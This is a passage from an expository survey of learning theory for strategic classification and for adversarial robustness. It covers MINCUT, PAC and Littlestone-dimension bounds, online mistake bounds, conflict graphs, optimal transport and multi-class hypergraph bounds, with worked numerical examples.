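Krishnaswamy and colleagues gave no theoretical analysis of how much MINCUT overfits, but a companion paper provides the tools for one. It uses the standard probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework. The goal is to find a classifier whose error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most ε above that of the best classifier of a given type. Without manipulation, the number of examples required is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension, so halving ε takes four times as many examples.

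Ordinary training can fail completely when agents respond to the classifier. *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example with the same structure as the market for produce. Suppose half of all past crates were rotten and half were decent. A buyer who trains on them learns to accept crates that look decent. This rule makes no errors on the data, but the buyer then accepts every rotten crate once its seller makes it look decent. Accepting only crates that look fresh would be a perfect rule, but no past crate was fresh, so ordinary training gives the buyer no reason to choose it.

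Zhang and Conitzer instead minimise the strategic loss, which counts a classifier's errors after each past agent has switched to the best description it could present. To calculate this loss, the learner needs the manipulation graph and the true descriptions and classes of past agents. The number of examples needed then depends on the VC dimension of the *effective* classifiers, which record which agents are accepted after responding.

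This dimension can be far smaller than the original one. Suppose customers prove their savings with a bank statement and can move money elsewhere first, so they can report less than they have but not more. Whatever set of balances a bank accepts, the customers who qualify are those with at least the lowest accepted balance. Every classifier therefore acts as a threshold, and the VC dimension falls from infinity to 1. A charity can't use these statements to help only people with low savings, because richer people can always imitate poorer ones.

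Manipulation can also increase the VC dimension. Suppose there are three agents and eight certificates, one for each possible group of agents, and only the members of a group can show its certificate. The learner may accept exactly one certificate. Without manipulation, such classifiers have a VC dimension of 1. But by choosing the right certificate, the learner can accept any group of agents, so the effective classifiers have a dimension of at least 3. With more agents and certificates, the dimension can be arbitrarily large.

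#### When MINCUT generalises

A learner that considers only truthful classifiers can consider all of them, however complicated, and still learn from a limited sample. A truthful classifier can't reject x and accept x′ if a chain of arrows leads from x to x′. If no chain joins any two descriptions in a set, truthful classifiers can accept any subset of it and reject the rest. The VC dimension of the truthful classifiers is therefore the size of the largest such set, which Zhang and Conitzer call the intrinsic VC dimension of the graph.

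A workshop version of *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* shows that a minimum cut gives the truthful classifier with the fewest errors on a sample. The network has the same structure as MINCUT's, with the source and sink exchanged. The intrinsic VC dimension therefore determines how many examples MINCUT needs. In a transitive graph, with that many examples, MINCUT also performs nearly as well as the best classifier of any kind.

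The intrinsic dimension is 1 for bank statements. It is infinite in the example with two continuous features, because no applicant with both features can imitate another. The credit data lie in between. Four yes-or-no features that may be missing allow 81 descriptions, and the largest set without arrows consists of the 32 with exactly one feature missing. With 15 such features, as many as in the Australian data, the largest set has about 3.1 million descriptions. A training sample of 307 applicants can't cover these, which helps explain why MINCUT worked with four features but not with all of them.

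#### Different people, different motives

When COVID-19 tests were scarce, people who could work from home or take paid leave often wanted one. Some people on low incomes without leave avoided tests because they feared losing pay. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) allows for such differences. Each person places a value r on acceptance, which is negative for someone who prefers rejection. The learner's examples include r as well as the person's true features and class.

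The strategic VC dimension is the largest number of people, each with a description and a value of r, whom the classifiers can sort in every possible way once everyone has responded. It replaces d in the usual formula for the number of examples. With separable costs, as in Hardt and colleagues' example of books, it is at most 2 for any type of classifier if nobody is indifferent. Every classifier then acts as a threshold on people who want to get in, as it does in that example. For people who want to stay out, the least costly rejected description sets a second threshold.

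If manipulation is measured by the same distance for everyone, the dimension for linear classifiers with k features is k + 1, the same as without manipulation. With the weights suitably scaled, a person willing to move their features a distance of up to r to be accepted can raise their score by exactly r, so manipulation only adds a known amount to each score.

If everyone has a different cost function, the dimension can be infinite even with two features. Sundaram and colleagues place any number of people at almost the same point in a plane. They then draw a circle with one point on it for each possible list of people to accept. Each person can move anywhere within a polygon whose corners are the points for the lists that name them. A line that separates one of these points from the rest accepts exactly the people on its list, because only they can reach it. In general, no number of examples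 is enough to learn such classifiers.

Even with enough examples, finding a good rule can be computationally hard. Suppose some linear rule makes no errors and everyone has the same costs. The learner can find such a rule in polynomial time if every undeserving person values acceptance at least as much as every deserving person does. If these values can be arbitrary, finding a linear rule that makes no errors on the sample is NP-hard.

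#### The number of arrows

In the certificate and polygon examples, each agent can choose among many changes. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* shows that the number of available changes is what matters. If no description has more than k outgoing arrows, and the classifiers have VC dimension d without manipulation, the strategic VC dimension is about d log k, up to a factor logarithmic in d.

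A counting argument explains the logarithm. m agents can present at most m(k + 1) descriptions, and only the classifier's decisions about these affect who gets in. Classifiers with VC dimension d can make at most roughly (m(k + 1))^d combinations of these decisions. Sorting the agents in every possible way requires 2^m combinations, which is more than these classifiers can make once m is much larger than d log k. In the certificate example, each of the three agents can show four certificates, and each additional agent would double the number of certificates every agent can show.

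*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) confirms that when agents have an unlimited choice of descriptions, learning can be impossible even with very simple classifiers and costs. An agent succeeds if the classifier accepts at least one description the agent can feasibly adopt, so a simple rule can produce a complicated set of successful agents. The paper also shows that enough geometric structure makes learning possible again.

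A learner who doesn't know the graph needs more information. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* considers a finite list of N possible graphs, one of which is correct, and a learner who sees each past agent's true description and the one the agent presented. If some classifier makes no errors, about (d log k + k log N)/ε examples are enough. Among the graphs that contain all the observed changes, the learner prefers the one with the fewest arrows, because a graph with too many arrows also contains those changes.

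Learning is harder if each agent has its own range of possible changes and the learner never sees that range. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) proves that a learner that must choose its final classifier from a given list may need a number of examples proportional to the length of the list. A learner can hope to need fewer only if it can also choose classifiers outside the list, such as one that accepts whatever either of two listed classifiers accepts.

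### Judging applicants one at a time

A new lender may have no truthful records to learn from. For each applicant, it announces a rule, the applicant responds, and the lender later finds out whether the applicant deserved the loan. Online learning theory counts the lender's total mistakes, even if an opponent chooses the applicants. In the simplest case, the lender has a list of rules and knows that one of them makes no mistakes.

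Suppose a bank knows that exactly one of 100 kinds of document is reliable. Some good applicants have no document but can obtain any kind. Every other applicant has one document and can show it or hide it. Among these applicants, only those with the reliable kind are good.

If the bank could see which documents each applicant really had before choosing a rule for them, it would make at most one mistake. It would accept applicants without documents and reject those with a document, until it rejected someone with the reliable document and so learned which document was reliable.

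Now suppose the bank has to announce its rule first and sees only what the applicant presents. If it accepts document 17, a bad applicant who has that document gets in, and the bank rules out one of the 100 documents. If it accepts no documents, it turns away a good applicant and learns nothing. If it accepts people who present no documents, a bad applicant hides theirs, and the bank can't tell which document they had. A bank that doesn't randomise can therefore make 99 mistakes.

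*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* proves that this difference is general. It uses the Littlestone dimension d of the list of rules, which is the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case when no one manipulates. A learner who sees true descriptions first makes at most about d log k mistakes, and one who sees only what agents present makes about d·k, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the bank's case, d is 1 and k is 100.

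The logarithm comes from an algorithm that takes a weighted vote among many copies of an ordinary online learner. When the vote wrongly rejects a deserving agent, the perfect rule must accept at least one of the things the agent can present, but which one is unknown. The algorithm therefore replaces each copy that was wrong with several new ones, one for each thing the agent can present, and divides half of the old copy's weight among them. The number of copies grows by a factor of about k with each such mistake, but the number of mistakes depends only on the logarithm of that factor.

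#### The exact number of mistakes

A bound based on k can be much too high. If every agent can present every description, k may be infinite, but any rule then accepts either everyone or nobody, and the learner knows which is right after a single mistake.

*Strategic Littlestone Dimension* gives the exact worst-case number of mistakes for any list of rules and any graph, if the learner doesn't randomise. The calculation uses a tree of possible mistakes. At each point in the tree, an opponent picks an agent with true description x. One branch covers the learner wrongly rejecting the agent at x, and there is another branch for wrongly accepting it at each description that x can become. Every path through the tree must fit at least one rule on the list. The strategic Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes on each path of the deepest such tree, and for the bank it is 99.

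When the learner wrongly rejects an agent, it sees the agent's true description, because the agent had no reason to change anything. But if it wrongly accepts an agent, the true description may be any that has an arrow to the one presented. The best algorithm keeps all the rules that fit the mistakes so far. It accepts a description only if learning that an undeserving agent presented it would lower the dimension of the remaining rules. Each mistake then lowers the dimension by at least 1, so the number of mistakes can't exceed the starting dimension.

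If every rule on the list makes some mistakes, a learner that doesn't randomise may make many more than the best rule. On some graphs, the learner's number of mistakes is at least proportional to k times the best rule's.

#### What randomising can achieve

The bank can do much better by accepting one document at random from those it hasn't ruled out. At first, a bad applicant then has only a 1/100 chance of getting in. If the bank rejects the applicant, it sees the applicant's document and rules it out without making a mistake. Even in the worst case, the bank makes only about 4 mistakes on average.

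Hutton and colleagues extend this idea to any graph, for a learner who draws each rule at random and reveals it before the agent responds. Their simplest algorithm usually picks a random rule from those remaining, but occasionally accepts everyone. When it accepts everyone, the agent has no reason to change its description, so the learner sees the true one and can remove every rule that would have misclassified the agent. A random rule is unlikely to make a mistake unless many of the remaining rules misclassify the agent, and in that case a round of accepting everyone removes many of them.

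With n rules, T agents and a probability p of accepting everyone, the average number of mistakes is at most

pT + ((1 − p)/p) ln n.

The best choice of p is about √(ln n / T). With n = 1,000,000 rules and T = 10,000 agents, the learner should accept everyone in 3.7% of rounds, and it makes at most about 730 mistakes on average. For infinite lists of rules with Littlestone dimension d, a similar algorithm makes at most about √(T·d·log k) mistakes.

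Randomising doesn't always help in the long run. Hutton and colleagues construct a graph in which an undeserving agent can present every document except the reliable one. A learner who accepts a random document out of 100 is wrong 99% of the time, and each mistake rules out only one document. Accepting everyone would reveal the agent's true description, and so the reliable document. But the opponent knows the learner's probabilities, and sends a different undeserving agent whenever the learner is too likely to accept everyone. Every learner therefore makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to the smaller of √(T·d) and d·k. Once T exceeds d·k², randomising can no longer beat the lower limit on mistakes for learners who don't randomise.

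When no rule is perfect, Hutton and colleagues' algorithm makes at most about √(T log n) more mistakes than the best rule on the list, the same rate as without manipulation. The best earlier bound grew roughly as T^(3/4). For T = 10,000 agents, these rates are 100 and 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. The earlier algorithm learned only from rounds in which it accepted everyone. The new one also learns from rejections, since rejected agents present their true descriptions. It must still accept everyone occasionally, even if that rule isn't on the list, because a learner limited to the list can't always match this rate.

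Randomising can backfire if agents don't see the current rule and respond to past ones instead. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* gives an example with such agents, using a graph with three descriptions and two possible rules, one of them perfect. Two standard randomised algorithms make more and more mistakes on this graph as the sequence goes on.

#### Continuous features

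Bounds that depend on the number of arrows are useless if agents can change a continuous feature by any small amount, because k is then infinite. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) obtains finite bounds for linear classifiers by assuming a margin, a gap between the true features of deserving and undeserving agents. The learner also has to know the agents' cost of changing their features.

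An agent who needs to change something moves just far enough to reach the boundary, so the learner can predict the direction and the maximum length of the move. Once the learner finds out the agent's true class, it replaces the reported features with adjusted ones. The main algorithm then finds the linear classifier with the widest gap between the two classes in the adjusted data, and repeats this after each new agent.

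Under certain conditions, this algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes, and agents change their features only finitely many times. If the agents are drawn at random from a suitable distribution, the classifier also converges to the one that separates the two classes' true features by the widest margin, even though the learner may never see those features directly. An earlier method, the strategic perceptron, also limits the number of mistakes, but agents may always have a reason to manipulate their features. In tests on synthetic data and data from a lending platform, the new algorithm generally made fewer mistakes and led to fewer manipulations.

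## An adversary that attacks both classes

In spam filtering and college admissions, the person behind an input wants one particular answer. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier err, considers an adversary who wants any wrong answer. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) mentions attackers who alter a few pixels in an image of a road sign to fool a car's sign-recognition system. Such an attacker may want the car to miss a stop sign or to detect one where there is none, so neither answer counts as "accepted". A minimum cut also gives the best classifier against this adversary, but the network joins different pairs of examples.

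### The conflict graph

Suppose every example belongs to class A or class B. The adversary can replace an input x with any input in a set N(x), for instance everything within distance ε of x, and the classifier sees only the replacement. A classifier is safe on an example if it assigns the example's true class to every input in N(x). Its robust error is the probability that it is not safe on a randomly drawn example. The optimal robust error is the lowest that any classifier can reach when the learner knows the distribution of the data.

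*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem with a conflict graph. Each example is a node weighted by its probability. An edge joins an A example and a B example if the adversary can turn both into the same input. Edges only join examples from different classes, so the graph is bipartite.

A classifier can be safe on only one end of each edge, because the adversary can turn both ends into the same input z, and the classifier gives z only one answer. The examples on which a classifier is unsafe therefore form a vertex cover, a set that includes at least one end of every edge. So every classifier's robust error is at least the weight of the lightest vertex cover.

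The learner can reach this bound. Given any vertex cover, the classifier can output A at every input that the adversary can make from an A example outside the cover, and B everywhere else. This classifier is safe on all A examples outside the cover. It is also safe on all B examples outside the cover, because if the adversary could turn one into an input where the classifier outputs A, that B example would conflict with an A example outside the cover, and the cover would miss the edge between them. The classifier can therefore be unsafe only on examples in the cover, so the optimal robust error is exactly the weight of the lightest cover.

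The lightest cover is also the smallest amount of data one has to delete before some classifier is safe on all the rest. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) uses it to find the fewest training points whose removal leaves the two classes at least a chosen distance apart.

### From covers to flows

Finding the lightest vertex cover is NP-hard for graphs in general, but a minimum cut finds it in a bipartite graph. The network has these edges:

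- from s to each A example, with capacity equal to its probability
- from each A example to every B example that it conflicts with, with infinite capacity
- from each B example to t, with capacity equal to its probability

In any cut with finite capacity, the A examples on the sink side and the B examples on the source side form a vertex cover. If an A example is not in the cover, it is on the source side. Every B example that conflicts with it must then be on the source side too, and so in the cover, because the edge between them has infinite capacity. The cut severs exactly the edges that link the examples in the cover to s or t, so the cover's total weight equals the cut's capacity.

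Conversely, every vertex cover gives a cut with the same capacity. The covered A examples and the uncovered B examples go on the sink side, and all other examples go on the source side. An infinite edge from the source side to the sink side would join two uncovered examples, so no such edge exists.

The weight of the lightest cover therefore equals the maximum flow, which matches A examples with B examples that the adversary can make indistinguishable from them. If all examples have the same weight, the maximum flow corresponds to the largest set of conflicting pairs that share no example, and this equality is the König–Egerváry theorem of graph theory.

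In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2021) use this count to calculate an upper limit on any model's accuracy on a dataset under attack. For example, if two conflicting pairs share no examples, every model fails on at least two examples. They compare their decision trees with this limit and also use it to choose how strong an attack to test. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri used a similar matching in their 2018 work on robust nearest-neighbour classifiers.

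The argument requires exactly two classes. With more than two, a conflict can involve several examples at once, so *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (2023) replaces the graph with a hypergraph.

### Four examples on a line

Suppose class A has examples at 0 and 2 on a line, with probabilities 0.35 and 0.20, and class B has examples at 1 and 3, with probabilities 0.05 and 0.40. The adversary can shift any example by up to 0.5. Without an adversary, a classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest example makes no errors. But the adversary can bring neighbouring examples together at 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5. The conflict graph therefore has three edges, which join 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and 2 to 3. Every vertex cover contains at least one of these three:

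| Vertex cover | Weight |
|---|---|
| B at 1 and A at 2 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 |
| B at 1 and B at 3 | 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 |
| A at 0 and A at 2 | 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 |

The maximum flow sends 0.05 from A at 0 to B at 1, and 0.20 from A at 2 to B at 3. The total of 0.25 equals the weight of the lightest cover, so the optimal robust error is 0.25. A classifier that labels points below 1.5 as A and the rest as B achieves this error. It classifies the examples at 0 and 3 correctly even under attack, but misclassifies those at 1 and 2.

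The flow also gives the adversary's strategy. The adversary moves all the B examples at 1, and 0.05 of the 0.35 at 0, to the point 0.5. It moves all the A examples at 2, and half of the B examples at 3, to the point 2.5. Both classes are then equally common at each of these points, so every classifier misclassifies at least half of the examples moved there, for a total error of at least 0.25.

If the adversary can shift examples slightly further, by up to 0.6, it can push every example over one of the nearest-example classifier's boundaries, so that classifier's robust error is 1. The optimal robust error stays at 0.25 until the shifts reach 1.5, because no new pairs conflict before then. At 1.5, the examples at 0 and 3 can meet, the optimal robust error rises to 0.45, and the learner can do no better than to answer A everywhere.

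Robustness doesn't always reduce ordinary accuracy. With shifts of up to 0.5, the learner can answer A up to and including 0.5, B from there to 1.5, A between 1.5 and 2.5, and B from 2.5 upwards. This classifier makes no ordinary errors and still has a robust error of 0.25. But once shifts can reach 1, a classifier that is safe on the examples at 0 and 3 must answer A at 1 and B at 2, so it gets both middle examples wrong even when they aren't shifted.

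In all these calculations, an example keeps its original class after the adversary moves it. Pydi and Jog (2021), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, note that even a perfect classifier can have a positive robust error under this definition. Other definitions compare the classifier's answer with the true class at the new position, so a perfect classifier has no error.

#### Confidence instead of a single answer

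Neural networks usually give each class a probability, and training often uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log of the right class's probability. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the conflict graph also determines the lowest possible value of this loss under attack. For each example, let q be the lowest probability of the right class that the adversary can force, so that the loss under attack is −log q. The values of q at the two ends of an edge can't add up to more than 1, because both examples can become the same input. A classifier can achieve any values that satisfy this condition by giving A, at each input, the highest q of all the A examples that can become this input, and giving B the rest.

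In the line example, the best values are 7/8 at 0, 1/8 at 1, 1/3 at 2 and 2/3 at 3. Within each matched pair, these values are proportional to the probabilities of the two examples. The classifier with the fewest errors corresponds to the values 1, 0, 0 and 1. Its cross-entropy loss is infinite because, when it is wrong, it gives the correct class probability 0.

### Matching with infinitely many inputs

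If features can take any value in a range, the adversary has infinitely many inputs to choose from, so the learner can't list them all as nodes. Optimal transport extends matching to this case. Suppose a pile of sand must fill a hole of the same volume, and moving a unit of sand from x to x′ costs c(x, x′). A transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each place in the pile to each place in the hole. The optimal transport cost is the lowest total cost of any plan that fills the hole.

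In probability theory, the pile and the hole are two distributions, each with a total of 1. A plan is then a coupling, which is a joint distribution of x and x′ whose marginal distributions are the pile and the hole. If the cost of moving a unit of sand is the distance it travels, the optimal cost is the earth mover's distance, or 1-Wasserstein distance.

For adversarial examples, the pile is class A and the hole is class B. The cost is 0 if the adversary can turn x and x′ into the same input, and 1 otherwise. The best plan moves as much as possible for free, so its cost C is the share of each class that it can't match with a conflicting example. If the classes are equally common, the matched examples of each class make up (1 − C)/2 of the whole population. This quantity takes the place of the maximum flow:

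optimal robust error = (1 − C)/2.

If no examples conflict, C is 1 and the optimal robust error is 0. If they all conflict, C is 0 and no classifier does better than a coin toss.

The counterpart of a cut is a pair of functions, f for A examples and g for B examples, with g(x′) − f(x) ≤ c(x, x′) for every pair of examples. The average of g minus the average of f can therefore never exceed the cost of a plan, and a theorem of Leonid Kantorovich shows that the best such functions reach the optimal cost. Every classifier gives such a pair of functions, in which g is 1 for the B examples on which the classifier is safe and 0 for the others, and f is 0 for the A examples on which it is safe and 1 for the others. The difference g(x′) − f(x) is 1 only if the classifier is safe on both examples, in which case the examples don't conflict and c(x, x′) is also 1.

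### When an optimal classifier exists

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, prove the formula under these assumptions:

1. The two classes are equally common.
2. The inputs form a Polish space, a broad category that includes finite sets and ordinary space with any number of dimensions.
3. The set N(x) is never empty and always contains its own boundary.
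4. N is upper hemicontinuous, which roughly means that a tiny change in x can't suddenly bring distant inputs within the adversary's reach.
5. The learner may use any measurable classifier, however complicated.

If the learner has to choose from a smaller group, such as linear classifiers, the formula gives only a lower bound on the error.

They also prove that some classifier reaches the lowest error. This needs proof because there are infinitely many classifiers, and their errors could approach a limit that none of them reaches. The proof finds the classifier much as Ford and Fulkerson find a cut. It starts with the A examples that the best plan can't match with a conflicting B example, moves to the B examples that conflict with them, then to the A examples matched with those, and so on. The classifier is safe on the A examples that this search reaches and the B examples that it doesn't.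 On the line, the search starts with the unmatched A examples at 0, reaches B at 1, and stops there, because B at 1 is matched only with A at 0. The classifier is therefore safe on the examples at 0 and 3.

#### Two normal distributions

The formula has an explicit solution if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance and opposite means. The best adversary shifts each class as a whole towards the other, and the best classifier is linear. In one dimension, with means of −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, the lowest possible error without an adversary is 2.3%. Shifts of up to 1 bring the means to −1 and 1, which raises the lowest error to 15.9% but leaves the best boundary at 0.

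With several features, the attack can change which classifier is best. Suppose one strong feature has means of −2 and 2 in the two classes, and 16 weak features have means of −0.5 and 0.5. All the features are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The adversary can shift every feature by up to 0.5, which is enough to erase the difference between the classes in all the weak features.

| Classifier | Error without an adversary | Error with an adversary |
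|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary classifier | 0.2% | 14.4% |
| Strong feature only | 2.3% | 6.7% |

The weak features are useful as long as nobody attacks them. Under attack, the best classifier ignores them, so the learner has to choose between ordinary and robust accuracy.

#### Unequal classes and equilibrium

In the line example, class A has a probability of 0.55 and class B has 0.45. Pydi and Jog extend the transport formula to classes with unequal probabilities. The plan must match all of the smaller class but can leave out part of the larger one. Here, the best plan matches 0.25 of class B at zero transport cost and the other 0.20 at a total transport cost of 0.20, so the optimal robust error is 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25.

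They also study the contest as a zero-sum game. The adversary chooses a new distribution for each class without moving any part of it more than ε, and the learner chooses where to answer A and where to answer B. In ordinary space of any dimension, with distances measured by a norm, both players have an optimal strategy, and it doesn't matter who moves first. The adversary's optimal strategy makes the two classes as hard to tell apart as possible, and the optimal robust error is the lowest ordinary error on the altered classes.

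Pydi and Jog call this a pure Nash equilibrium, but an adversary that chooses a new distribution can treat identical examples differently. On the line, it moves only some of the examples at 0 and at 3, which counts as randomising in the 2004 spam game.

For other Polish spaces, their results require the midpoint property, which means that for any two points there is a third exactly halfway between them. The order of moves still doesn't matter, but the theorems no longer guarantee an optimal classifier or, if the classes are unequal, an optimal strategy for the adversary. Both players can still get as close to the optimum as they like. Whole-number brightness levels, for example, lack the midpoint property. An adversary who can shift a pixel by half a level can't make levels 10 and 11 meet, because there is no level 10.5.

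Pydi and Jog also fix a problem with the definition of robust error. Even if a region has a well-defined probability, the set of inputs that the adversary can shift into it may not belong to the usual family of measurable sets. They show that using a somewhat larger family solves this.

### Estimating the optimum from samples

In practice, the learner has only samples from the two classes. Dohmatob adapts an algorithm that Harel and Mannor developed for statistical tests:

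1. Join each A example in the sample to every B example that it conflicts with.
2. Find a maximum matching, the largest set of edges that share no example.
3. Estimate C as the average of the unmatched shares of the two classes.

Suppose the sample has 100 examples of each class and the matching has 30 edges. The estimate of C is then 0.7, and the estimated optimal robust error is 15%.

Dohmatob assumes that the classes are equally common and proves that (1 − C)/2 is a lower bound on the error for a very general kind of attack. In this bound, two examples conflict if the attacker can replace one with the other, which can leave out pairs that the attacker can move to the same point halfway between them. With shifts of up to 0.5, the bound would include no conflicts on the line. In a space with the midpoint property, the graph should join examples up to 2ε apart, which makes the bound exact.

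The number of examples needed for a good estimate can grow exponentially with the number of features. With many features, even a large sample may contain few A examples close to any B example. The matching then finds few conflicts, however much the two classes overlap, so the estimated error is too low. MINCUT has the same difficulty with continuous features. Bhagoji and colleagues still used matching on pairs of image classes to set a standard for judging trained networks.

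### How the boundary moves as the adversary gets stronger

Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification: Necessary Conditions and Geometric Flows*, start with the best ordinary classifier and follow its boundary as ε increases. Suppose a classifier on a line answers A to the left of a boundary b and B to the right. Let p_A and p_B be the densities of the two classes, each multiplied by the probability of its class. If the learner moves the boundary slightly to the right, the classifier becomes safe on A examples near b − ε and unsafe on B examples near b + ε. At the best boundary, these two effects balance:

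p_A(b − ε) = p_B(b + ε).

When ε is 0, the boundary is the point where both classes are equally likely. As ε starts to increase, the boundary moves towards less common inputs, where the adversary has fewer examples to attack.

In their example, the two classes are equally common and normally distributed. A has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and B has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The best ordinary classifier answers A between −2.57 and 1.24. With shifts of up to 0.1, the equation gives a wider interval, from −2.83 to 1.31.

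Satisfying the equation doesn't guarantee that the classifier is optimal. Trillos and Murray prove that it is optimal for small enough ε if the densities are smooth and cross at finitely many points, with different slopes at each crossing. They do this by constructing a transport plan whose cost matches the classifier's error, much as one can prove that a cut is minimal by finding a flow of the same value.

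In two or more dimensions, the shape of the boundary also matters. The adversary adds to the ordinary error every correctly classified example within ε of the boundary. For small ε, the probability of such an example is roughly ε times the length of the boundary, with more weight on stretches where examples are dense. The adversary therefore acts almost like a penalty on long boundaries, which tends to make the best boundary shorter and smoother.

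Trillos and Murray illustrate this with inputs that cover a disc of radius 1 evenly. An input at distance r from the centre belongs to class B with probability r, so the best ordinary classifier answers A inside a circle of radius 0.5. The ring just outside this circle is larger than the ring just inside it, and the circle shrinks as ε grows. In two dimensions, its radius satisfies

2r² − r + ε + 2ε² = 0.

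For ε = 0.05, the radius is about 0.44. When ε reaches about 0.089, the radius is 0.35. Beyond this point, answering B everywhere gives a lower error than using the circle, so the best classifier changes abruptly. Trillos and Murray's equations don't track such jumps. Their theorem for higher dimensions also assumes that the equation for the moving boundary has a smooth solution, which they expect but don't prove. In later work with Bungert, they extended the connection with boundary length to every ε by changing how they measure length.

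### Comparison with the strategic cut

With a transitive graph, MINCUT also finds a lightest vertex cover in a bipartite graph, but it joins an undeserving agent to a deserving one only if the undeserving agent can present the deserving one's description. A conflict graph also joins the two if only the deserving one can present the other's description, or if both can change to the same description.

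In the table for the line example, B is the accepted answer, so agents at 1 and 3 deserve to be accepted and agents at 0 and 2 don't.

| Who changes the inputs | Lowest error, shifts up to 0.5 | Lowest error, shifts up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary, in both classes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| An adversary, in class A only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Agents who all want the answer B | 0 | 0.05 |

The second row corresponds to the spam game. If only class A can move, its examples must move the whole distance to a B example, so the adversary needs shifts twice as large to do the same damage.

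In the third row, some changes help the learner. With shifts of up to 1, the learner can choose to accept only inputs above 3. Deserving agents at 3 then move up and get in, while undeserving agents at 2 can't get past 3. The only error is the rejection of the deserving agents at 1. An adversary that attacks both classes would never move the deserving examples at 3 above 3. Its changes can never help the learner, because it can always leave an input alone.

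This is also why only MINCUT needs a transitive graph. Limited shifts aren't transitive, and as in the example of families buying books, a truthful classifier has to accept everyone or no one. MINCUT would therefore have an error of 0.45 for both sizes of shift, compared with 0 and 0.05 in the third row. The cut against an adversary remains optimal because, as in the spam network, no route can chain several changes.

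Researchers working on adversarial examples have taken little notice of strategic classification. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal's 2019 paper, Dohmatob's paper and Pydi and Jog's paper cite neither work on it nor the 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues. The closest link is Pydi and Jog's citation of a 2016 paper on randomised prediction games, which builds on the games of Brückner and colleagues.

Sundaram and colleagues connect strategic classification to adversarial classification. If the undeserving people in their model want to be accepted and the deserving ones want to be rejected, everyone tries to be misclassified, as an adversary would. Their strategic VC dimension generalises an adversarial version that Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal introduced in 2018. This connection concerns how many examples a learner needs, not minimum cuts.

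## More than two classes and randomised classifiers

The minimum-cut method against an adversary that attacks both classes depends on a graph with one side for each class. With three or more classes, such as the ten in handwritten digit recognition, a cut is no longer guaranteed to find the best classifier, and a classifier that chooses labels partly at random can beat every deterministic one.

### Three examples in a triangle

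Suppose three classes have one example each, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. The examples are equally likely, and the adversary can shift any of them by up to ε. Two examples can meet halfway along a side once ε reaches 0.5. All three can meet only once ε reaches about 0.577, the distance from each corner to the centre.

A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. If ε is 0.55, every pair of the three examples conflicts, so the classifier can be safe on only one of them. It is right at most one third of the time under attack.

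A randomised classifier gives each class a probability at every input and draws its answer from those probabilities. The adversary knows the probabilities but has to choose the input before the draw. When an input could have come from either of two examples, the classifier can give each of their classes probability 1/2. It is then right at least half the time, wherever the adversary moves an example.

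No classifier does better. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the lowest probabilities of a right answer that the adversary can force on the three examples. The best classifier solves this linear program:

- maximise (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3
- subject to q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1, q₁ + q₃ ≤ 1, q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1, and no q below 0

Adding the first three constraints gives 2(q₁ + q₂ + q₃) ≤ 3, so the accuracy is at most 1/2. For a deterministic classifier, each q is 0 or 1 and only one can be 1, so the accuracy is at most 1/3.

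If ε is 0.6, the adversary can move all three examples to the centre. The three class probabilities there add up to 1, so the program gets the stricter constraint q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1, and randomising does not help.

| Shifts up to | Best deterministic accuracy | Best randomised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

### The conflict hypergraph

The last two rows have the same conflict graph, because every pair conflicts in both. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* therefore uses a conflict hypergraph, whose hyperedges can join any number of examples. A set of examples forms a hyperedge if they all belong to different classes and the adversary can turn them all into the same input. Each single example is also a hyperedge.

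If example v has probability p_v, the best accuracy under attack for any finite set of examples is the solution of

maximise Σ p_v q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and Σ q_v ≤ 1 over the examples in each hyperedge.

As with two classes, classifiers can achieve exactly the values that satisfy these constraints. At each input, the classifier gives each class a probability equal to the highest q among that class's examples that can become this input. The examples with these highest values form a hyperedge, so the probabilities add up to at most 1, and the classifier can give the rest to any class.

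The adversary solves the dual program. It assigns a weight to each hyperedge, minimising the total weight while ensuring that the weights of the hyperedges containing each example add up to at least that example's probability. In the triangle with ε = 0.55, each pair gets a weight of 1/6, and the adversary moves each example to one of its two meeting points with equal probability. Two classes are then equally common at each meeting point, so even a classifier that knows this strategy is right at most half the time.

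Randomising helps here only if no example is too common. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, always answering with the first class is right 40% of the time, and the best randomised classifier is still right 50% of the time. If one example has a probability of 0.6, always answering with its class is right 60% of the time, and no randomised classifier improves on that. In general, the best accuracy is the largest of the three probabilities or 1/2, whichever is higher. (The paper prints this formula as a loss, but it gives the accuracy.)

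### Why two classes give whole numbers

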